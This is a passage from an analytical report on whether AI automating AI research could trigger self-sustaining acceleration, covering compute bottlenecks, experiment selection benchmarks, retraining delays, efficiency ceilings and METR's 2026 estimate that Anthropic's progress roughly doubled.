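A weakness in the data limits both estimates. Laboratories do not publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. The ratio was not constant at the Allen Institute for AI, where development compute rose from about the same as final-run compute to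 4.6 times as much between the two sets of models that Morrison and colleagues studied. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include staff who do no research, and their formula treats all researchers as equally able.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which a laboratory gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. Using AI systems instead of people as the labour would make the experiment cheaper. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either input alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, the inputs are strong complements.

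### Whether better algorithms supply more experiments

One of Davidson's main replies is that fixed compute does not mean a fixed number of experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many trial models of the same capability on the same chips. It can also run twice as many AI researchers, provided that running them becomes cheaper at the same rate. Algorithmic efficiency, A, would then multiply both inputs:

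(a(AL)^ρ + (1−a)(AK)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × (aL^ρ + (1−a)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Research input would double each time efficiency doubled, whatever the value of σ. Acceleration would again require only that r be above one, even if labour and experiments could not replace each other at all.

However, the reply fails if experiments have to be close to frontier size. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of a laboratory's chips for a month. The laboratory can then run 100 of them a month. Better algorithms would make both the experimental models and the frontier model more capable, but they would not change how many experiments fit on the chips.

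Davidson answers that if near-frontier experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. He sees no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result.

This is good evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, in which progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments, but weaker evidence against a milder form. Research staff grew rapidly over the same years, which could have offset some of the shortage. Part of the measured progress may also have come from older inventions becoming more valuable as training runs grew, a gain that would stop on fixed hardware. Epoch AI counts these scale-dependent innovations as a separate compute bottleneck.

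Efficiency may also grow at different rates for the two inputs. Distillation, for example, can reduce the compute needed to run AI researchers without reducing the compute needed for a trial training run. If σ is below 1, the slower of the two improvements would limit the whole process.

Davidson's last argument is that the formula assumes one bottleneck can hold back all research, whereas a laboratory needs only one route to better AI that does not depend on large experiments. It might improve the software that lets a model use tools, or train on data that its own models generate. But generating data also takes compute. Olmo 3's developers used 4.9 million GPU-hours on another type of chip to produce synthetic data, in addition to the 8.34 million GPU-hours of training.

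### Whether small experiments are enough

A laboratory could avoid much of the bottleneck if experiments with small models reliably showed what would work in large ones. Josephson regards this as a crux of the debate over a software intelligence explosion. The saving could be large because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and tokens grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

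Their comparison of two Transformer designs tested whether the normalisation layers should come before or after the main operations in each block, a question the field had taken nearly three years to settle. They trained 1,535 models with 4, 34 or 134 million parameters, using many different settings. Putting the layers before the operations, which was also the field's answer, gave better results over the range they studied and made good settings easier to find. By their compute ratios, all the runs together took less compute than five runs of a one-billion-parameter model. At 20 tokens per parameter, the total is about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

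This result supports Davidson's view that careful work at small scale can replace large experiments. It also shows how more labour could help, since searching hundreds of settings thoroughly takes much more effort than most researchers put in. The search matters most for small models, so a laboratory could do most of its tuning at small scale and run only a few large trials to confirm the result.

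However, the researchers chose a question whose answer they already knew. A laboratory with a new idea would have to decide whether a small advantage would last at a scale thousands of times larger. Even in this case, the researchers could not have settled that from the extrapolated curves, because the answer depended on whether both designs had the same floor.

Past inventions give mixed evidence on how much small runs would miss. In models of at most about 29 million parameters, Gundlach and colleagues could see that the Transformer outperformed the LSTM and that its advantage grew with scale. Researchers with good small experiments could therefore have recognised the most important scale-dependent invention early. But multi-query attention helped small models only a little, so researchers relying on such experiments could easily have rejected it. Reinforcement learning poses a similar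 problem, since Khatri and colleagues found that the method that performs better on a small compute budget can have a lower performance ceiling.

Research on training data is harder still to do at small scale. Loss is a good guide to capability only while the training data stays the same, and small models often score too poorly on benchmarks for those scores to be used instead. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their method to research on models. If better data produced much of the past progress, as Millidge argues, small experiments would be most useful for research on data, but that is also where they are least reliable.

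### How well AI systems choose experiments

Researchers can also save compute by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability in 20 AI models with eight unpublished research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, the model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, but could not write or run code. A separate agent, the same in every attempt, did the programming and ran the experiments on one H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

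At least two human experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and the same limits. There were 24 experts in all, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. They express the result as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed for a score / compute the model needed for the same score

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost about $280 on average with Opus 5.5 and about $9,100 with a human expert, including salary.

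The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, regardless of the compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration. The models have therefore recently improved mainly at reaching a good result with fewer experiments. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget needs this kind of improvement, but it would also need better final results to keep advancing.

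In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as having 2.3 times as much experiment compute. With ρ = −0.5 and a = 0.5, it would raise the ceiling from four times the present speed to about nine times. If the multiplier kept growing, the ceiling would keep rising. However, a result from small tasks may not apply to the experiments that matter at a frontier laboratory.

Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons for doubt. Their tasks need only one chip, and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes. The models also do not have to decide which problems are worth solving. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the multiplier of the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop was not statistically significant. The lower figure also understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions, because the human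 experts had the score available.

The models also had weaknesses in judgement. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, so they could ignore any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, although doing so would have helped it tell real improvements from luck.

None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. Most tuned known methods or combined them. The human experts did not invent anything either, so the result may be due more to the limit of 40 hours on one chip than to a difference between people and AI. Still, the benchmark gives no evidence that AI systems can find an idea as important as the Transformer with little compute.

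### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more AI labour could directly make up for limited experiment compute. They required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model searched more of the literature, wrote down numerical predictions and set conditions for stopping an experiment early. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, and the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% range is 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance, but the same model's efficiency also rose across its lower reasoning settings.

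A researcher who could predict an experiment's result would not need to run it. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. Models have so far closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will not change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the present trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. The remaining errors could matter more than their size suggests if they involve the surprising results that researchers most need to discover.

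Better choice of experiments could strengthen the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues found too weak in 2026. Their calculation left this ability out. Jaffe and Sherburn add it, using their finding that the multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points. This equals a gain of ln 2 / 4.6, or about 0.151, per point. For a fully automated laboratory, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes roughly

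0.151s + γ(1 − s) > 0.154

where s is the share of research spending that goes to experiments, and the rest goes to running AI researchers. The value of an additional ECI point, measured in extra copies of an AI researcher, is γ, which Cunningham and colleagues put at 0.15 to 0.30. A γ above about 0.21 would meet the condition for almost any split of the spending.

This result depends on full automation. If a third of the spending still went to human researchers, the condition would hold only if γ were in the upper half of its range and experiments took no more than about 30% of the spending. The calculation also assumes that skill at choosing experiments improves as fast at the scale of a frontier laboratory as on one chip.

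The threshold that γ must exceed, 0.154, is uncertain too, with a plausible range of about 0.12 to 0.23. At the lower end, even a laboratory that spent nearly everything on experiments would meet the condition. At the upper end, the laboratory would have to spend more than half of its research budget on running AI researchers, even with the highest estimate of 0.30.

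## How training time and efficiency ceilings limit acceleration

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can perform a fixed number of FLOP a day. Even if its AI researchers find better training methods quickly, it won't have a better model until its chips have trained one. The fifth premise of the case for self-sustaining acceleration is that neither this training time nor a limit on software efficiency ends the acceleration early.

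### What a doubling of efficiency buys

Suppose a laboratory's chips need three months for each training run. If efficiency doubles, the laboratory can train for another three months and get a model with twice the effective compute, worth about 2 to 4 ECI points. Or it can train a model as good as the last one in half the time, about six and a half weeks. It can also split the gain, for instance by training for nine weeks with 1.4 times the effective compute. In general,

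efficiency gain = gain in effective compute × reduction factor in training time

A lab that always chose the better model would finish at most four runs a year. Faster research would make each model a bigger improvement on the last, but it would not make new models arrive sooner.

The best length for a run depends on how fast methods improve, because a run normally keeps the methods it started with. Suppose efficiency grows at a rate g and the laboratory wants the best possible model by a certain date. A run of length T then uses methods that are T out of date by the end, so its effective compute is proportional to

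T e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the continuous growth rate of efficiency. That is about 11 months if efficiency triples each year, about five months if it grows tenfold each year, and about six weeks if it doubles every month. A laboratory therefore has good reason to halve the length of its runs whenever the growth rate doubles.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

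### Whether retraining would block acceleration

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson's rough central estimate is that software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the laboratory has to use one doubling to halve the length of its training runs.

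Five doublings correspond to λ − β = 0.2 in the growth law. In the earlier example with that value, retraining would move the point of infinite efficiency from 7.7 years to 9.2, or 19% later. The effect depends on r, since the number of doublings needed is

N = 1 / (p(1 − 1/r))

where p is the number of times the pace doubles when the amount of parallel research labour doubles. The table uses a p of 0.3, the central value in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

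| r | Doublings before the pace doubles | With retraining | Added time until the formula reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 21 | 5% |
| 1.5 | 10 | 11 | 10% |
| 2.5 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 17% |
| 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 20% |

Retraining matters most when progress would otherwise accelerate very fast. If one doubling of software would otherwise double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings and make the process take 71% longer.

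This calculation assumes that laboratories shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson also simulated a sudden change, in which AI takes over the research just after a 100-day run and software already improves about ten times as fast as in 2025. The laboratory then uses half its training compute for research and half for further training. The further training has little effect at first, because it adds to a total that took 100 days to build up. After 60 days, total effective compute is only 1.6 times its starting level.

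| Doublings before the pace doubles | Months to infinity without retraining | With a 30-day first run | With a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the process about three times as long if the first run takes 100 days and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but not stop it. He thinks the process would be unlikely to finish in under ten months unless laboratories had already cut their runs to a month or less, or could greatly improve models without retraining them. In the simulation, new training adds to the old total, so a laboratory that had to start again from nothing would take longer than simulated.

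### Steps that have to happen in order

Davidson's result also depends on how much of a training run can happen in parallel. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run in sequence. A three-month run with a million steps takes about eight seconds per step. To finish it in a day, a lab would have to use fewer steps or complete each one in less than a tenth of a second.

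Experiments have the same problem, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each experiment requires better technology, such as faster chips. On fixed hardware, any speedup would have to come from software.

Trammell adds that a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work and combine their results. If the tools for this improve as fast as research input grows, the usual condition for acceleration still holds. If they improve more slowly than research input but faster than the software itself, progress still accelerates, though less quickly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Few researchers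 have studied which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and measuring when additional agents stop helping.

Davidson and Houlden assume that a laboratory never pauses for people to understand a new system, check its safety or assess legal risks, but such pauses would limit acceleration. Suppose a new model currently takes 12 months of research, three months of training and one month of testing. If research and training became ten times as fast but testing still took a month, the total would fall from 16 months to 2.5, and new models would arrive about six times as often. Even if research and training took no time at all, the month of testing would keep new models from arriving more than 16 times as often as they do now.

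In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses "generation time" to mean the time taken by one trip round the feedback loop. If generation time has a minimum, a laboratory can complete only a finite number of generations by any given date, so capability cannot become infinite by then, contrary to what the simple formula predicts. Growth could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a month and doubled effective compute, effective compute would rise 4,096-fold in a year. At the tenfold yearly growth that Davidson and Houlden take as the recent rate, the same increase would take 3.6 years.

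Even with a minimum generation time, progress could keep accelerating if each generation brought a larger proportional gain than the last. But Ord finds it quite plausible that the gain would stay about the same. Progress would then accelerate while the generation time fell, continue at a high but steady growth rate once it reached its minimum, and level off near a ceiling.

### Improving a model without retraining it

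A laboratory can improve an existing model without training a new one, by giving it better tools, running it more efficiently or doing more post-training. If pretraining takes three months on a cluster, reinforcement learning with the same 3.75% share of compute as DeepSeek's R1-Zero would take three or four days.

These shortcuts also have limits. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning approached a performance ceiling, which was higher when the starting model was stronger. Ord expects very short loops, such as an agent repeatedly redesigning its own tools, to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same. The most useful pattern might therefore be many rounds of post-training between occasional full runs. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find no direct evidence on how much such methods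 could reduce the delay.

### How far efficiency could rise

Efficiency must have some limit, because no software could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. This limit is separate from the floor E in the loss law.

The ceiling is easy to see for some parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Kernels that run at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two. For software as a whole, Davidson and Houlden had to estimate the ceiling much more roughly, using human learning as a reference point.

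Some researchers assume that the first AI system able to do all AI research will take about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and that a human learns over a lifetime with the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching human learning would then make training 10,000 times as efficient. They widen this estimate to a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times, then list ways software might learn more efficiently than people.

| Possible advantage over human learning | Gain in efficiency |
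|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| A larger share of data relevant to the task | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
| Changes like those that make some people abler than others | 3 to 10 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

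These gains multiply to between 4 and 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper figure to 10, partly because some gains may overlap. Adding the gap to human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated system. At tenfold growth a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

How much more efficient training must become to match human learning depends on how much compute the first such system takes. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would be 20 times as large as Grok 4's. If a run the size of Grok 4's were enough, training would need to become only 500 times as efficient.

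The largest item in the table is also doubtful. Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain has about 10¹⁴ adjustable connections but receives only about 10⁹ pieces of data, one per second for 30 years. By the Chinchilla law, that is far too little data for a network of this size. The refitted formula implies that a training run that balanced model size and data well could reach the same loss with about 50,000 times less compute, close to the factor of about 30,000 that Besiroglu calculated for them. But that run would train a language model with about 290 million parameters on 7 billion tokens. Such a model is far less capable than a person, so either brains do not follow this law or a second of experience contains much more information than a token.

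Past progress gives little support for the upper end of the range. Language-model efficiency improved an estimated 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is only a little over four factors of ten, and part of that gain depended on larger training runs. Davidson and Houlden say their estimate involves guesswork and is hugely uncertain.

Progress could also stop well below the highest possible efficiency. Ord notes that neural networks may be far from the best kind of algorithm, and that training data may lack the information needed for some skills. AI systems can generate and check their own data in mathematics and programming, but Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive real-world feedback.

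### How much progress could fit into one year

Davidson and Houlden used these estimates to simulate progress after AI takes over all AI research, with compute held constant. They drew four quantities at random from the following ranges.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
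| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is what a laboratory would get from replacing every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers surveyed estimated, on average, that this would speed up all AI progress fivefold. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so the survey average implies a tenfold speed-up of software progress. Their growth formula gives a 15-fold speed-up, but they chose a median of eightfold to be cautious.

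Their estimate of r began at 1.4, based on computer vision. They raised it to about 4 to account for better capabilities and post-training, then lowered it to 1.2 because compute would be fixed and improvements would become harder to find. In the simulation, r also falls steadily as software improves, reaching zero at the ceiling. Acceleration ends when r falls to 1, and an r that starts at 1.2 gets there after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 factors of ten away, efficiency has risen only about 70-fold by then, and progress slows from that point on.

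Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Three years of progress means a thousandfold increase in effective compute. They put the chances of the same gains within four months at about 40% and 10%.

These forecasts depend mostly on the assumed initial speed-up. Since software accounts for only half of recent progress, making three years of progress in one requires software to improve six times as fast as before, and making ten years of progress requires 20 times. Davidson and Houlden assume an initial speed-up between 2 and 32, with each doubling in that range equally likely. If the pace then stayed constant for a year, the chance would be 60% for three years of progress and 17% for ten. The full simulation gives 57% and 18%, so feedback and the ceiling hardly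 change the result.

A shortage of experiment compute would therefore matter a lot. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute. If it were 0.67 and the two inputs had equal weight, even unlimited labour could make research only four times as fast at first, which is too slow to fit three years of progress into one.

Retraining made little difference in a separate version of the simulation. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For more than ten years of progress in one year, the chance was 19% with retraining and 17% without it. Retraining slows an accelerating process, but it also makes a slowdown less severe, because a laboratory can lengthen its runs again as research slows. This version assumes that run length can always keep pace with research, so it does not test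 what happens when runs reach a minimum length.

Chan and colleagues forecast a faster acceleration. Using average values from Ho and Whitfill's study, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, if r stayed constant and no other bottlenecks appeared. Allowing for retraining as Davidson does would extend this to about 23 months. They also use a λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but λ is usually below 1. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years, even without allowing for retraining.

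### Why a growth spurt can end early

The forecasts treat software as a single quantity, so they leave out the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI can improve only some parts of the training process. In their example of two processes whose compute costs add up, the effect of improving the second process on overall efficiency is proportional to its share of the total cost:

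share = A₁ / (A₁ + A₂)

The second process's share of the total cost falls as AI makes that process more efficient, which weakens the feedback loop. Suppose the two processes start with equal costs, and that the loop would be three times as strong as acceleration requires if AI could improve both. Because AI can improve only the second, which accounts for half the cost, the loop starts at 1.5 times the required strength. Once the second process is twice as efficient, it accounts for a third of the cost, and the loop is only just strong enough for acceleration. By then, overall efficiency has risen by only a third.

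The size of a growth spurt therefore depends on how much of the required compute AI can cut. If the part that AI cannot improve accounts for only 1% of the compute, efficiency can rise up to 100-fold, which equals two years of progress at the recent rate.

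## What laboratories measured in 2026

Forecasts of self-sustaining acceleration depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research, and for years surveys were almost the only evidence. In the second half of 2026, three of the largest laboratories gave some account of how automation was affecting their own progress. The most detailed account comes from outsiders to whom Anthropic gave access.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

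From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, had a team at Anthropic equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

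METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

Outsiders can check only a small part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Seeing the material might not settle the matter, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations.

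### A bend in the capability index

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, says the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few benchmarks connect it to Epoch AI's public data, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one on each side of a breakpoint:

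acceleration = slope after the breakpoint / slope before it

METR estimates that Anthropic has progressed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The choice of breakpoint can greatly change the measured speedup. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses the fits Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. Moving the breakpoint to Opus 4.6 raised the factor to 4.28, with growth rising from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. But Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the larger factor mostly reflects one new model, which scored about eight points higher, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old pace.

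A single jump is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than a lasting change in slope, because one unusually good training run could cause it. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make that interpretation hard to defend, and including the latest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

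A mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change in slope. On this fit, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the new model took ten weeks to affect researchers' results. The post also suggests that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. That would be more worrying than a steady 1.9 times, because the pace would still be rising, but the scores are too uncertain to distinguish this pattern from noise.

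When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own record could be the better guide to the acceleration. The index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers, so the acceleration may be smaller on research problems that are hard to score.

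Anthropic's internal estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the report's private version was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at a doubling of progress, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed it in July. The agreement between the two estimates only modestly supports either, because both come from Anthropic's data.

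### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and other changes for the rest. It had no decisive evidence for this figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. According to EconoTimes, METR thinks that other factors probably contributed to the gains of late 2025, and that AI systems had not yet carried out major training tasks independently.

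METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mention it, and one of them considers it the largest factor, according to dprkay. Another prefers an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

Some employees gave far higher figures for their own work, with estimates reaching 12 times by October in informal polls on the company's internal Slack. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. METR's earlier research is another reason for caution. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, recalls a trial in which software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial took place in early 2025, with much weaker models and less experienced users.

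METR has since tried a more controlled method, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that a newer model can make a large difference even to people who already have a capable one. But the study was a pilot with one task, and AI should help most with this kind of task because anyone can check the result by timing the script.

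### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling a laboratory's overall progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' speed, because researchers are only one of its inputs. Cotra (2026) works out the required speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

The calculation starts from effective compute. The growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute add up, so if training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply all of the acceleration. Let s be the share of past progress that came from software. To double the total, software progress must become faster by a factor of

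(2 − (1 − s)) / s = (1 + s) / s

This is 2.5 if software accounted for two thirds of past progress and 3 if it accounted for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, with an exponent of 0.5 on each in the production function, and that experiment compute follows its previous trend. The speed of software progress then rises only with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

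Faster progress also makes ideas harder to find sooner, so the speed-up of labour has to keep growing to hold the faster pace. Cotra therefore raises the present figure to about ten, but says it could be substantially higher or lower. Because this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, Cotra thinks the polls may be roughly right.

A tenfold speed-up in this sense is like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

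This result depends heavily on the weights. Ryan Greenblatt sets out a similar model in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. He considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible. He also assumes that software supplies two thirds of progress, so software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast.

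| Exponent on labour | Speed-up of labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 | 21 |

None of these figures adjusts for ideas getting harder to find, and that adjustment can be very large. Suppose efficiency tripled each year before the acceleration, and software progress has since run at twice that pace for six months. Efficiency is then 1.7 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. If returns to research, r, are 1.2, each further step takes about 1.6 times as much research input. On Cotra's weights, the labour needed to sustain the doubled pace rises from four times the original amount to ten times. If software progress had instead run at three times the old pace for those six months, the labour needed to sustain it would rise from nine times the original amount to 56 times.

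Cotra's figure of ten is therefore near the bottom of the range these assumptions imply. If Anthropic's researchers are not working tens of times faster, either the true acceleration is at the low end or something besides AI labour contributed to it.

### What the code record suggests

The amount of code that researchers write gives an independent check. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa converts this into a speed-up of research with the formula

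U = M^β

where U is the speed-up, M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate of U depends little on how well code can replace other work, ranging from 2.75 to 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2. If code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers will move their time away from coding. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute for other work, they will spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same output.

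The quality of the code matters more. If AI helps most with code that was never very important, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The estimate falls further, to between 1.8 and 2.1, if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same purpose, which is a rough central estimate from METR's early-2025 trial. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

That speed-up is far below Cotra's ten, although the two figures are for different dates. Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate it would have reached about 21 times by October, for which the formula gives a speed-up of 4.6. Output would have had to rise 100-fold for coding alone to give a speed-up of ten. Cotra's figure can therefore be right only if AI also helps a great deal with the rest of a researcher's job, such as choosing ideas and interpreting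 results. Kwa's estimate leaves out such help, so it could be too low. But METR found that AI was not yet doing major training tasks by itself, which makes a very large effect less likely.

### When faster researchers get more compute

Cotra's calculation holds experiment compute to its old path. Karthik Tadepalli, who built GovAI's simulation, thinks that a laboratory would not behave this way. Faster researchers have more ideas to test, which makes each additional chip more valuable. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's exponents:

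pace of software progress = (uL)^0.55 × K^0.45

Here L is the number of researchers, u is the factor by which AI speeds them up, and K is research compute. With this formula, one more unit of compute raises the pace by

0.45 × (uL/K)^0.55

The laboratory should keep adding compute until this gain is worth no more than the compute costs. If neither the price of compute nor the value of progress has changed, that happens when uL/K is back at its old level. With the same number of researchers, K must therefore rise by the same factor as u. The pace of progress then rises by

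u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of this gain comes from faster researchers and 45% from the compute bought to keep up with them. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that 80% split the same way, AI's direct share would be 44% (0.55 × 80%), additional research compute would account for 36%, and the remaining 20% would have other causes.

The argument holds for any formula in which doubling both compute and effective labour doubles the pace of progress. The value of one more chip then depends only on the ratio of the two, so the best response is to raise them together. The choice among such formulas changes only how much of the progress is credited to each input.

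On Tadepalli's account, labour would also have to speed up much less. For software progress to become 2.5 times as fast, researchers would have to be only 2.5 times as fast, provided that they also had 2.5 times as much research compute as they otherwise would. Kwa's estimate from the code record is the same. The match could be a coincidence, especially since Kwa's figure is from the spring, but it shows that progress can become twice as fast without a tenfold speed-up of labour.

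METR's statement about training compute does not rule this out, because experiment compute could have grown faster than before while training compute did not.

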